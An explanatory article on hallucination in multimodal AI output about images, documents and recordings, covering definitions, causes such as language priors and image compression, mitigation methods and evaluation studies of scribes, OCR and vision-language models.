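# Hallucination in multimodal AI output: grounding, human review and evaluation

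## What counts as a hallucination in output about images, documents and recordings

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than text. Companies use such models to pull figures out of photographed invoices, archivists to transcribe old scans, and blind people to find out what a photograph shows. Doctors use AI scribes, software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. In each case the user wants a report of an image, a document or a recording, which is called the source. A hallucination is content in the output that is presented as if the source supported it when it does not. If a scribe's note lists a referral for a blood test that nobody in the consultation ordered, the referral is a hallucination, though it is worded as confidently as the rest of the note.

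### From pixels and sound to words

Most multimodal models that write about images or sound have two main parts. An encoder turns the image or sound into numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The decoder is a language model like those behind text chatbots.

The encoder cuts a photograph into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a tutorial on these systems, calls a visual token. A small connecting layer converts these tokens to the format in which the decoder handles words. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted tokens sit in the decoder's context next to the words of the user's question. The decoder computes which token is likely to come next, given the image, the question and its own output so far, then adds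 that token and repeats the step. A few designs have no separate encoder. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites Fuyu-8B, which feeds the patches to the language model almost raw.

The encoder compresses images heavily. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages these into 256 visual tokens. If an A4 page fills the height of that image, each token covers a square of paper almost two centimetres on a side, enough for several lines of small print. A token holds many numbers and can carry a good deal of detail, but the decoder works from the tokens, not the pixels. Other models compress less. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that accepts images at their own resolution and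 merges only four neighbouring patches into each token.

Models usually process a scanned page the same way as a photograph. Sound first becomes a spectrogram, a chart of the recording's energy at each pitch over time, which the encoder turns into a fixed number of tokens per second. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) presents a model that uses one encoder for pages, photographs, audio and video, whereas most earlier systems used separate encoders for vision and sound.

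Every word of the output therefore depends on both the compressed source and the language prior, which is what the decoder's training on text makes likely to come next, regardless of what the source shows. For example, a number is likely after "Total due: £" even if the page has no legible number. In the extreme case, called a mirage, the decoder confidently describes an image that nobody supplied. Testers look for mirages by input ablation, which means running the same test with the image, page or sound removed.

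### Unsupported and untrue

If a photographed museum label misprints the date of the Battle of Hastings as 1067, a transcription that gives 1067 is faithful to the label and contains no hallucination, even though the date is wrong. A transcription that gives the correct year, 1066, does contain a hallucination, because 1066 does not appear on the label.

Historians and auditors generally want misprints left uncorrected because they are part of the evidence, though many other readers would prefer the correction. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran 17 text-reading systems on 175 pages from the archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship and found that the multimodal models among them corrected spelling silently and inconsistently. Qwen 3.6, for example, corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone, so the result was neither the original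 text nor a clean modern edition.

Some researchers define the term more widely. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) includes any conflict with the input, which it calls a faithfulness hallucination, or with established knowledge of the world, which it calls a factuality hallucination. One of its factuality examples is a model identifying a photograph of the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids, but that answer also misdescribes the photograph. The two kinds are hard to separate in pictures because recognising what a picture shows takes knowledge of the world. They are much easier to separate in an invoice or a recorded consultation, where somebody can point to the printed figure or the spoken word.

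A further distinction is between hallucination and ordinary misreading. Gardella and colleagues classify an "e" that comes out as a "c" on a degraded page as a recognition error, and a word that suits the sentence but is not on the page as a hallucination. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) draws a similar distinction for speech, separating fabricated content from sound-alike words and meaningless repetition. The distinction helps in finding the cause of an error, but it is less useful to people who rely on the output, since a 3 that comes out as an 8 does the same damage either way. An acceptance test should count both as unsupported content and tag the likely cause separately.

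### Invention, substitution and omission

Unsupported content can be an invention, which matches nothing in the source, or a substitution, which replaces something in the source with something else. An omission is relevant source content that the output leaves out. Omissions need a separate count because a system can reduce its hallucinations by writing less.

In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) found invented details, substitutions and false reports of missing information in one experiment. Ten pharmacists used camera glasses to film simulated interviews about patients' medicines, and a scribe built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in 2,160 fields from 100 of the films. It got 46 fields wrong. The scribe invented pain as the reason for one medicine, although nobody in the recording had mentioned it. It also replaced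 a prostate drug with a bladder drug, recording dutasteride/tamsulosin as solifenacin/tamsulosin. In ten fields, it marked information as missing when it was there.

When the researchers reran the test with the soundtrack alone, those ten omissions became 358. Fields with wrong content rose only from 36 to 52, a difference that could be chance. Nearly all the change was in omissions, which can't be seen from the fall in overall accuracy from 98% to 81%. How many of the 358 count as omissions depends on the source they are checked against, which has to be defined before counting. For example, the strength of a tablet is printed on the box and may never come up in conversation, and accuracy on the field for strength and form dropped to 28% without the pictures. A scribe that marks an unspoken strength as missing is correct if the source is the soundtrack, but has left out a dose if the source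 is the whole interview.

Evaluators also have to decide what the output should have included. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, counts an omission only if the missing information was necessary for safe and effective care. Research on images has mostly not addressed this question. Bai and colleagues explain that people who judge captions mind a wrong object more than a missing one, so studies of object hallucination pay little attention to coverage. A buyer can therefore learn very little about omissions from a good score on such a test.

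In clinical notes, omissions may well be more common than hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a count by Asgari and colleagues over 12,999 sentences, with a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found a similar pattern. Of 20 AI scribes from vendors that the province had approved, nine invented patient information in simple tests, 12 recorded information incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health, according to the press report *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. The audit figures count products that failed at least once, so they are not error rates.

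For images, researchers usually sort hallucinations by what the false statement is about. Bai and colleagues use three headings:

- Category: the output names an object that is not in the image, or names the wrong kind of object. In their example a caption mentions benches and a fence that do not exist.
- Attribute: the object is there but a property is wrong, as when the caption gives blossoms the wrong colour.
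- Relation: the objects and their properties are right, but the caption misstates how they stand to one another, for instance who is standing around whom.

Chen and colleagues instead use object, attribute and scene levels. They classify a counting error, such as reporting three dogs as four, as an object-level error, whereas Bai and colleagues classify it as an attribute error. Published rates for "object hallucination" are therefore not always comparable.

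Output about video can also contain errors about time. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists misordered events, misjudged durations and miscounted repetitions. In *TOC-Bench* (2026) tests, current models could often make yes-or-no judgements about time but were less reliable at counting repeated events or recovering their exact order.

Speech researchers also distinguish hallucinations from other transcription errors. The usual score, the word error rate, combines wrong, missing and extra words, as *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) explains, so it includes trivial errors such as an extra "the". In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" to mean fluent text that is unrelated to the speech. The clearest case is a recording with no speech. The correct transcript is then empty, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts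 in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out, so any text is invented.

### One invoice, four outputs

Suppose a clerk photographs a supplier's invoice and asks a multimodal model for the total. The net amount, £1,205.00, is legible, but glare hides the tax line and two digits of the total, leaving £1,??6.00.

| Output | Type | What the photograph supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Total due: £1,386.00" | Invention | The first digit, the 6 and the pence. The 3 and the 8 have no basis in the image. |
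| "Total due: £1,205.00" | Substitution | The figure is on the page, but it is the net amount. |
| Supplier, date and net amount, with no mention of a total | Omission | Everything in the output. The clerk gets no sign that the total is missing. |
| "Total due: £1,??6.00. Two digits are unreadable. Please retake the photograph." | Abstention | Everything in the output. |

Abstention means that the output says the system cannot tell, or that the input is missing or unreadable, and gives no answer on that point. It is the right result here, even if a guess would have been correct. A model might add 20% tax to the net amount and return £1,446.00, and this might exactly match the total on the paper invoice. But no legible part of the photograph gives the tax rate, and a delivery charge would have made the sum wrong. The figure is a hallucination if the model presents it as the printed total,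 though it would be fine as an estimate with its assumption stated.

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets a rule for each character in a benchmark of degraded identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. The output must include every character that a person could make out, even a blurred one, and leave blank only those that nobody could identify. By that rule, answering "total illegible" for a partly legible total would also be a fault, because it omits digits that anyone can read.

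Telling a model to abstain does not always stop it from inventing text. Gardella and colleagues instructed their models not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as illegible. Most of the models they show still produced plausible words for a patch of microfilm with no recoverable text.

### Why readers miss these errors

A reader who doubts a summary of a contract can search the contract for the name or sum in question. A photograph or an hour of speech has no text to search, so the reader has to find the right line in the image and zoom in, or find the right minute of the recording and replay it. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* notes that an answer drawn directly from pixels or sound does not indicate which region or interval supports it. Grounding should solve this problem by tying each statement to a place in the source that the reader can check.

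Many readers never see the source. For example, an invoice total appears as a number in an accounting system, and a second doctor reads the note weeks after the consultation. A judge model, which grades another model's output, has the same problem if it receives only the text. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, adds that users who lack the time or expertise to verify fluent output may accept it uncritically.

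The text itself gives few signs of these errors. Older text-recognition software tends to fail visibly, with garbled letters in the middle of a word. Gardella and colleagues describe substitutions that replace one person's name with another's, or one country with another, and leave a sentence that still reads well. Most of these errors occurred in clearly legible parts of the page, so a reviewer who checks only the smudged passages would miss them.

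Blind and low-vision users cannot independently confirm a description, according to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026). *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which these users tested a prototype that recognised food items such as drink cans and bags of chips. Even with repeated attempts, they identified only half of its errors, a catch rate (the share of real errors that a human reviewer finds) of 50%. This result covers one prototype and one kind of object, so it can't be used as an estimate for today's models. However, a sighted clerk who never opens the photograph has even less information than a blind user holding the item.

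*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that, as a workaround, these users retake the photograph from another angle or run it through several apps and compare the results. This makes some sense because disagreement is a warning sign, as when the models in the Uruguayan test filled the same unreadable patch with different words. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models with similar language priors can make the same wrong guess.

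## Why models describe things an image does not show

A false statement about an image can start in the encoder, in the decoder or in the question. Training and scoring also affect whether a model guesses when it cannot see the answer. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can make mistakes even after reading the image correctly. These causes often act together, and experiments have separated them better for whole objects, such as a chair or a cap, than for fine detail.

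### Detail lost in the encoder

If the encoder turns two different images into nearly the same numbers, the decoder cannot distinguish them. With compression as heavy as Gemma 3's, the few pixels that separate a 3 from an 8 in small print may barely change a visual token. The decoder still has to produce a digit, and tends to produce the one its language prior makes most likely.

The evidence that imprecise visual features are a separate cause is indirect. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) weakened parts of the decoder in five open models, which reduced false reports of objects absent from the image. In three of the five, the change made no real difference to errors about an object's attributes. The researchers suggest that attribute errors may come from imprecise visual features, but they did not test the encoders.

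Estimates of how often faulty perception causes hallucinations are rough. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 200 hallucinations that attributed about 16% to faulty perception, 20% to reasoning that drifted and 10% to both, leaving more than half unassigned.

### Objects that usually occur together

Tables and chairs appear together in so many training images and captions that a model may report a chair whenever it detects a table. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built a test called HalluScope to distinguish errors caused by such associations from errors caused by poor perception. For each photograph, they calculated which objects tend to appear with the ones shown, then chose the most likely object that was missing.

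One photograph of a baseball game showed a bat, a belt, sunglasses, a chair and a person, but no baseball cap. The models had to say whether it contained a bat, a statue (absent and unrelated to the scene) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible). A fourth question, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", assumed the cap was there, so a model had to reject the premise to answer correctly.

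The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 3,000 photographs.

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Question presupposes the plausible object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

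The first two columns suggest that these models usually perceive whole objects well enough. Accuracy falls by roughly 8 to 38 points when the absent object is plausible, which suggests that the models rely on learned associations between objects that often appear together. Faulty labels may explain part of the fall, because software rather than people confirmed that each object was absent. It is more likely to have missed a plausible object, such as a cap in a baseball photograph, than an unlikely one, such as a statue.

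### Questions that presuppose an object

Every model did worse again when the question presupposed that the object was there. LLaVA-1.5 accepted the false premise about 94% of the time. The last two columns are not strictly comparable, because random guessing gets half the yes-or-no questions right but doesn't help with the fourth question. Even so, the best model accepted a false premise in more than a third of cases.

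Business prompts often assume that the page contains what they ask for, as in "What is the purchase-order number?" Asking "Does this page show a purchase-order number, and if so, what is it?" allows the model to answer no. The HalluScope results suggest that the second wording is safer, though Khayatan and colleagues did not test rewording as a remedy.

### Whether the fault lies in the encoder or the decoder

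In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of a model causes object hallucinations. They used LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, and POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. For the questions LLaVA-1.5 got wrong, they bypassed the decoder and compared the image directly with the phrase "A photo of a [object]". They could do this because LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a common set of numbers. They took a close match as a sign that the object was there.

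This check gave the right answer to 83% of the questions that the full model got wrong. Ren and colleagues conclude that object hallucinations come mainly from the decoder's language prior.

The 83% does not support that conclusion for invented objects. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 sometimes misses objects that are in the image and sometimes reports objects that are not. Its published precision and recall imply about 410 missed objects and only about 90 invented ones. The encoder check was right on 98% of the missed objects but on only about 14 of the invented ones. It found a match in nearly every case, and a rule that always answered "present" would have scored about 82% on these mistakes.

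The experiment shows that LLaVA's decoder can miss an object that the encoder has detected. When the model named an absent object, the encoder check usually marked it as present too. Those errors therefore come partly from the encoder, or from the threshold that the researchers chose for a match.

Ren and colleagues also compared the decoder's next-word probabilities with and without the image. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence averaged 1.20 when LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered incorrectly, so the image had less influence on the wrong answers. This fits the language-prior account, but the result is a correlation, and most of the wrong answers were again denials.

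Liu and colleagues give better evidence on invented objects. They used activation patching, a method for finding which components inside a network affect its answer. It takes three runs for each question:

1. In the clean run, the model answers with the image intact, and the researchers store the output of every component in the decoder.
2. In the corrupted run, they add enough random noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance.
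3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but restore the stored output of one component.

The measure for each run is the score for the correct answer minus the score for the wrong one. The component's effect is this difference in the patched run minus the difference in the corrupted run. A large positive effect means the component carries visual information that helps the model reach the correct answer.

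The researchers ran this on 1,000 POPE questions per model, choosing questions about plausible objects that were absent from the image. In each model, between 26 and 48 components stood out, and they fell into two groups. Those in the grounding pathway had more effect when the model correctly said that the object was absent, and those in the hallucination pathway had more effect when it wrongly said that the object was present. The same two groups appeared in all five models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and two sizes of InternVL3), although the individual components differed.

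Liu and colleagues tested whether the hallucination pathway causes errors by turning down its output, in most models to a quarter or a half of normal strength. On 400 new questions, object hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. The largest reduction was in Llama 3.2 Vision. The smallest was in LLaVA-v1.6, where the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0%, a difference of at most eight answers. Turning down randomly chosen components did not help, and switching off the grounding pathway reduced every model to chance performance.

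This is fairly strong evidence that the decoder contributes to invented objects. Liu and colleagues also infer that visual evidence was neither missing nor weak, but this inference is weaker. They base it on the questions where the models hallucinated, where restoring grounding components pushed the answer towards the invented object. The stored outputs came from a run that had ended in the wrong answer, so any component that carries the answer would push that way. A faulty encoder could produce the same pattern.

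### Subtracting the language prior

If the language prior causes the error, one repair is to measure the prior and subtract it. This is called contrastive decoding. For each new token, the model runs once with the image and once without it. Each run gives every candidate token a score, and the method combines the two:

adjusted score = score with image + α × (score with image − score without image)

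The number α sets the strength of the correction, and a value of zero leaves the scores unchanged. Suppose a photograph shows a batter in a helmet, and the model has generated "The batter is wearing a". With the image, "cap" scores 2.0 and "helmet" 1.8, so "cap" would be the more likely next word. Without the image, "cap" scores 3.0 and "helmet" 0.5. With α at 1, the adjusted scores are 1.0 for "cap" and 3.1 for "helmet". The image lowered the score for "cap" and raised it for "helmet", and the formula amplifies both changes.

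NoLan is a version of this method. Its stronger variant recalculates α for every token and raises it when the two runs give similar probabilities, which suggests that the prior is dominating. On LLaVA-1.5, as the theory predicts, false reports of absent objects fell from about 93 to about 32 in 1,500 questions, based on the published precision and recall.

On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same variant had the opposite effect. Overall accuracy rose from 83.7% to 88.6% because the model denied far fewer objects that were present, but false reports of absent objects rose from about 8 to about 96 in 1,500. Ren and colleagues present the result as an improvement. That is true of accuracy, but the result is much worse for anyone worried about invented content.

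The gains are also smaller when models write freely. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 image questions, NoLan cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 76% to 68%. NoLan's second run increased the time per token by 37%, compared with 65% for an older method that contrasts the clear image with a distorted one. Users of commercial models usually can't apply NoLan because it requires the scores of every candidate token.

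The prior also holds useful knowledge, such as how words are spelled and which objects are physically possible. In *From Suppression to Repair*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) similarly object to methods that suppress internal components linked to hallucination, because the same components may help the model understand the image. Their alternative moves the model's internal states towards those it has when processing faithful descriptions. With this method, LLaVA-1.5 ran at 81% of its normal speed.

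### Why training permits a model to ignore the image

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues trace hallucination to ordinary training. The model receives an image, a question and the correct answer for each example. Training adjusts the model to minimize its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, averaged over all examples.

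The argument compares two ideal models. One uses both the image and the question, and its lowest possible loss is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once both are known. The other ignores the image and gives each answer the probability it has for that question across the training data. Its lowest loss is H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference between them is:

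loss of the text-only model − loss of the best model = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once you know the question. When it is small, a model that ignores the image can get close to the lowest possible loss.

Suppose that a training set often includes the question "What colour is the banana?" The colour is always clear in the picture, and it is yellow in 95% of cases and green in the rest. A model that uses the image can reach a loss of zero. A text-only model gives yellow a probability of 0.95 and green 0.05. With logarithms to base 2, its average loss is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. Now suppose that the question is about the pence on an invoice total, and that every value from 00 to 99 is equally likely. Without the page, the average loss is log₂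 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is over twenty times as much.

Training still favours a model that uses the image, by 0.29 bits in the banana case. Ahmed and colleagues argue that other factors can outweigh this small advantage, mainly the decoder's earlier training on text, which lets it predict likely answers from the start. Their result describes a model that ignores every image, and such a model would do badly on a training set full of invoices. It is more realistic to apply the formula to each type of question separately, because a model can read documents properly and still rely on the prior for questions about bananas.

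The loss also doesn't constrain the model's answer when the image is missing or wrong, because ordinary training sets contain no such examples. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model then answers as if it had the image that usually goes with the question. That behavior would produce a mirage, but the assumption does not follow from the formula.

To measure how much images help, researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 4,751 questions, once with the image and once without. The image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. The table shows averages over the five models in per cent, with small mismatches due to rounding.

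| Domain | Correct without image | Correct with image | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12 | 89 | 77 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9 | 84 | 75 |
| Infographics (InfographicVQA) | 34 | 88 | 54 |
| Chest radiographs (VQA-RAD) | 31 | 67 | 36 |
| Pathology images (PathVQA) | 28 | 46 | 18 |
| Radiology, multiple choice (ReXVQA) | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| Video frames (Video-MMMU) | 39 | 49 | 11 |
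| Mixed academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| Medical knowledge (MedXpertQA) | 41 | 43 | 1 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn that these gains do not estimate the information term in the formula. For example, the MMMU-Pro gain is small because the models got nearly everything wrong even with the image, and the limit on answer length cut some replies short. The microscopy and medical rows are more worrying for anyone who relies on such benchmarks, since the models scored almost as well without the image.

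The most direct test of the training argument used one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After researchers fine-tuned it only on answerable questions paired with the right image, it answered as if a blank or wrong image supported the question 96.4% of the time, up from 44.7%. The judge model tended to overcount such answers, but that can hardly explain an increase this large.

Brevity may explain part of the effect. The training answers were typically only three tokens long, which left no room for a remark about the image. Instructing the original model to answer directly was enough to raise its rate to 89.9%. Asking for "just the number" in an automated workflow may have the same effect.

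### Scores that reward a guess

A test that measures plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I cannot tell". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so a developer who tunes a model to maximise that score teaches it to guess.

If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

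This arithmetic shows what the incentive is, but not how far it shaped any particular model. Experiments by Ahmed and colleagues do show that choosing a model by accuracy can favour the one that guesses more. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained only on answerable questions got 56.2% right on genuine images, while a version that also learned to decline got 51.8%. But when the images were blank or wrong, the first version gave unsupported answers to 96.4% of the questions and the second to only 6.1%. The second version also declined 22% of the questions that it should have answered.

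### Reasoning that goes wrong after correct perception

A model can read every bar on a chart correctly and then compare the wrong two. *MM-THEBench* (2026) uses "reasoning hallucination" for errors like this, where the model takes an unsupported step or makes an invalid deduction. It uses "perception hallucination" for cases where the model misses, invents or ignores something in the image.

*MIRAGE* (Dong, Ni and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) isolated reasoning errors by using questions about images that the models had perceived correctly. The models still made mistakes that better perception alone would not prevent, most systematically in spatial reasoning about complex relationships, such as geometric patterns across several images.

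An unrelated benchmark, also called *MIRAGE* (2025), shows that reasoning can both help and hurt. One model had to count the red cups to the right of a kitchen roll. It located the roll, described what was around it and correctly counted two. In another example, a model mistook ten chopsticks for ten pairs, multiplied correctly and answered 20.

Training a model to reason at length may make its perception less reliable. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, which had 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all five perception tests. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also found that reasoning variants hallucinated more than their base model.

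One possible reason is that a long chain of reasoning fills the decoder's context with the model's own words. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) suggests that extended reasoning may increase reliance on the language prior and reduce attention to the image. Measurements by Ren and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5 are consistent with this, although that model does not reason at length. The KL divergence between its probabilities with and without the image fell from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, which means the image had much less effect on the model's predictions by then.

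### Which models the evidence covers

Of the experiments described here, only the comparison across ten domains included recent commercial models, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer their makers' latest. That comparison shows how often such models can answer without the image, but not why they invent content. The Stanford mirage study also tested frontier systems for this behaviour, but did not examine its internal causes.

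The evidence about causes comes almost entirely from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Activation patching requires access to a model's internal components, which outside researchers don't have for commercial systems. HalluScope requires only a model's answers, so a buyer could ask any product the same kinds of questions.

Results are mixed on whether larger models hallucinate less. Ahmed and colleagues found that when models were given blank or wrong images, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 28% in the 72-billion version. On POPE, Ren and colleagues found almost no difference between the 7- and 13-billion versions of LLaVA-1.5, which scored 83.29% and 83.31%.

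## Why document readers invent text

In July 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox copier and found that the copy showed the wrong areas for some rooms. It gave one room an area of about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it only 14. The wrong digits were sharp and neatly printed. Kriesel's account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, also shows a cost table in which a 65 had become an 85. That error was noticed because costs in such tables normally rise from row to row. Eights could also turn into sixes, according to Digital Trends' *Changing numbers*.

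To save space, the copier cut each page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike and stored a single patch for each group. If it put a 6 and an 8 in the same group, one replaced the other. Text recognition played no part, since Kriesel had switched it off. Xerox first said that the factory settings were safe, but Kriesel reproduced the fault at the recommended compression level and above the minimum resolution. Xerox then confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

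Plausible substitution is therefore older than language models. But the copier could only reuse shapes from the same page, while a multimodal model can supply any word or name that its language prior makes likely.

### Classifying characters and writing text

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) software finds the lines of text on a page and classifies the shapes in them as characters. It mostly picks the character that best matches each shape, whether or not the result is a word, so a poor print of "Invoice" might come out as "lnvo1ce". A multimodal model generates the text, guided partly by what it has learned about which words are likely, so the same print will usually produce a real word, though it may be the wrong one.

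This difference helps a proofreader with words but not with numbers. A 3 misread as an 8 leaves a normal-looking number, whichever kind of system made the mistake.

### Spellings that models correct

A model can also change text that is legible. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems on 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters and rendered each text as a clean page. If "standard" became "sdanartd", the correct transcription was "sdanartd".

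The two traditional systems, Tesseract and docTR, never restored the original spelling of the scrambled English words. When Tesseract made a mistake, its output was within two character edits of the printed string 77% of the time. Most of the multimodal models did restore some words. Restorations made up 59% of the errors on scrambled words by olmOCR, a model specialised for documents.

Lee and colleagues describe that 59% as a share of all scrambled words, but olmOCR got only 4.8% of those words wrong, so 59% must be a share of its errors. This means it restored about 2.8% of the scrambled words, or roughly one per page in this test. This rate is much less alarming, though one silently changed word can still matter in a contract. Gemini 3 Flash restored none, so the problem isn't inevitable in general-purpose models.

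The scrambled words also caused errors elsewhere on the page. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both misread 0.35% of words on unaltered pages, so a test on clean documents would have shown no difference in accuracy between them. On pages with scrambled words, Gemini misread 0.41% of the unaltered words and Qwen misread 2.18%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers highlighted one word and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words of four to six letters, but none of the 138 with eight or more. It never restored a word whose letters the researchers had replaced at random, presumably because the result no longer resembled a real word. Sometimes it returned a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" instead of a garbled "Leonardo" in an article about innovation.

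Telling a model to transcribe exactly what is on the page helps only partly. In two small Qwen models, this instruction cut the extra errors by roughly 30% to 50%, but it also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

A model that outputs a plausible wrong word may still have used the page image. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared the probability of each output token with and without the image, using scans of Ancient Greek books. In olmOCR, the image had less influence when the model replaced a word with another real word than when it made ordinary letter confusions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image had more influence on the real-word substitutions, which suggests that the model was misreading the word on the page.

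### Lost resolution

DeepSeek-OCR is useful for testing how compression affects reading because it offers several compression levels, from 64 to 400 visual tokens per page. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rendered 112 English pages as clean images, then made a second set with every word replaced by random letters. The table shows the model's average precision in per cent, starting with the mode with the fewest tokens.

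| Mode | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88.0 | 19.8 |
| Small | 95.2 | 42.1 |
| Base | 97.9 | 61.7 |

PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, still reached 89.5% on the random letters, a drop of only 4.9 points. But MinerU, which Liang and colleagues also class as a traditional pipeline, scored under 10% because it misidentified the whole page as a single block of text.

Some of the changes were easy to miss. The model turned "Squeaker" into "Square" in one test sentence and "ayreadl" into "already" in another.

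Liang and colleagues' result shows how much accuracy in the compressed modes depends on predictable text. They conclude that most of that accuracy comes from hallucination, which overstates the result, because a word that the model infers correctly from context is still on the page. A page of random letters is an extreme case of unpredictable text, but an ordinary invoice also contains several strings that are hard to predict, such as account numbers and surnames.

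Lee and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 150 business documents containing ten-character product codes. Some systems extracted the codes directly from the page images. Others first transcribed the page and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which picked out the codes. The median F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong codes, was 68.6% for the direct systems and 93.5% for the two-step ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the direct models had about 4 billion parameters or fewer and Claude is probably better at finding codes in text.

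### Covered characters and blank fields

When a value is partly or fully covered, models may invent the hidden content instead of abstaining, according to *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for extracting fields from documents. He et al. tried to train models to stop doing this, using KIE-HVQA, their June 2025 benchmark of damaged documents, which has 400 test items.

Under a character-by-character rule, a model that sees "Beautiful" with the "e" partly covered and the "ti" completely hidden should keep the "e" and leave a space for the "ti". Writing the full word is wrong, even though any reader would guess it.

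The model first learned from worked examples of damaged text, then through reinforcement learning. In the second stage, it produced several answers for each image, a program scored them, and training made the answers that scored above average more likely.

The score, or reward, was a weighted sum of three similarities, one each for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final reading. Each similarity used the same formula:

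similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. "Beautiful" is two edits away from "Beau ful", so guessing the hidden letters still earns 1 − 2/9, or 0.78, for the final reading. This mild penalty for inventing text may be why the other parts of the reward mattered. A model trained on the final reading alone scored 54.1 on unclear characters, compared with 61.3 for one trained on all three parts of the reward.

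The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1 on the benchmark, against 35.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.2 for GPT-4o. He et al. describe the 28-point lead over GPT-4o as a gain in "hallucination-free accuracy". But the score is an average of string similarities, not the percentage of answers free of invented text. Their model was also trained on this task and answer format, unlike the commercial models.

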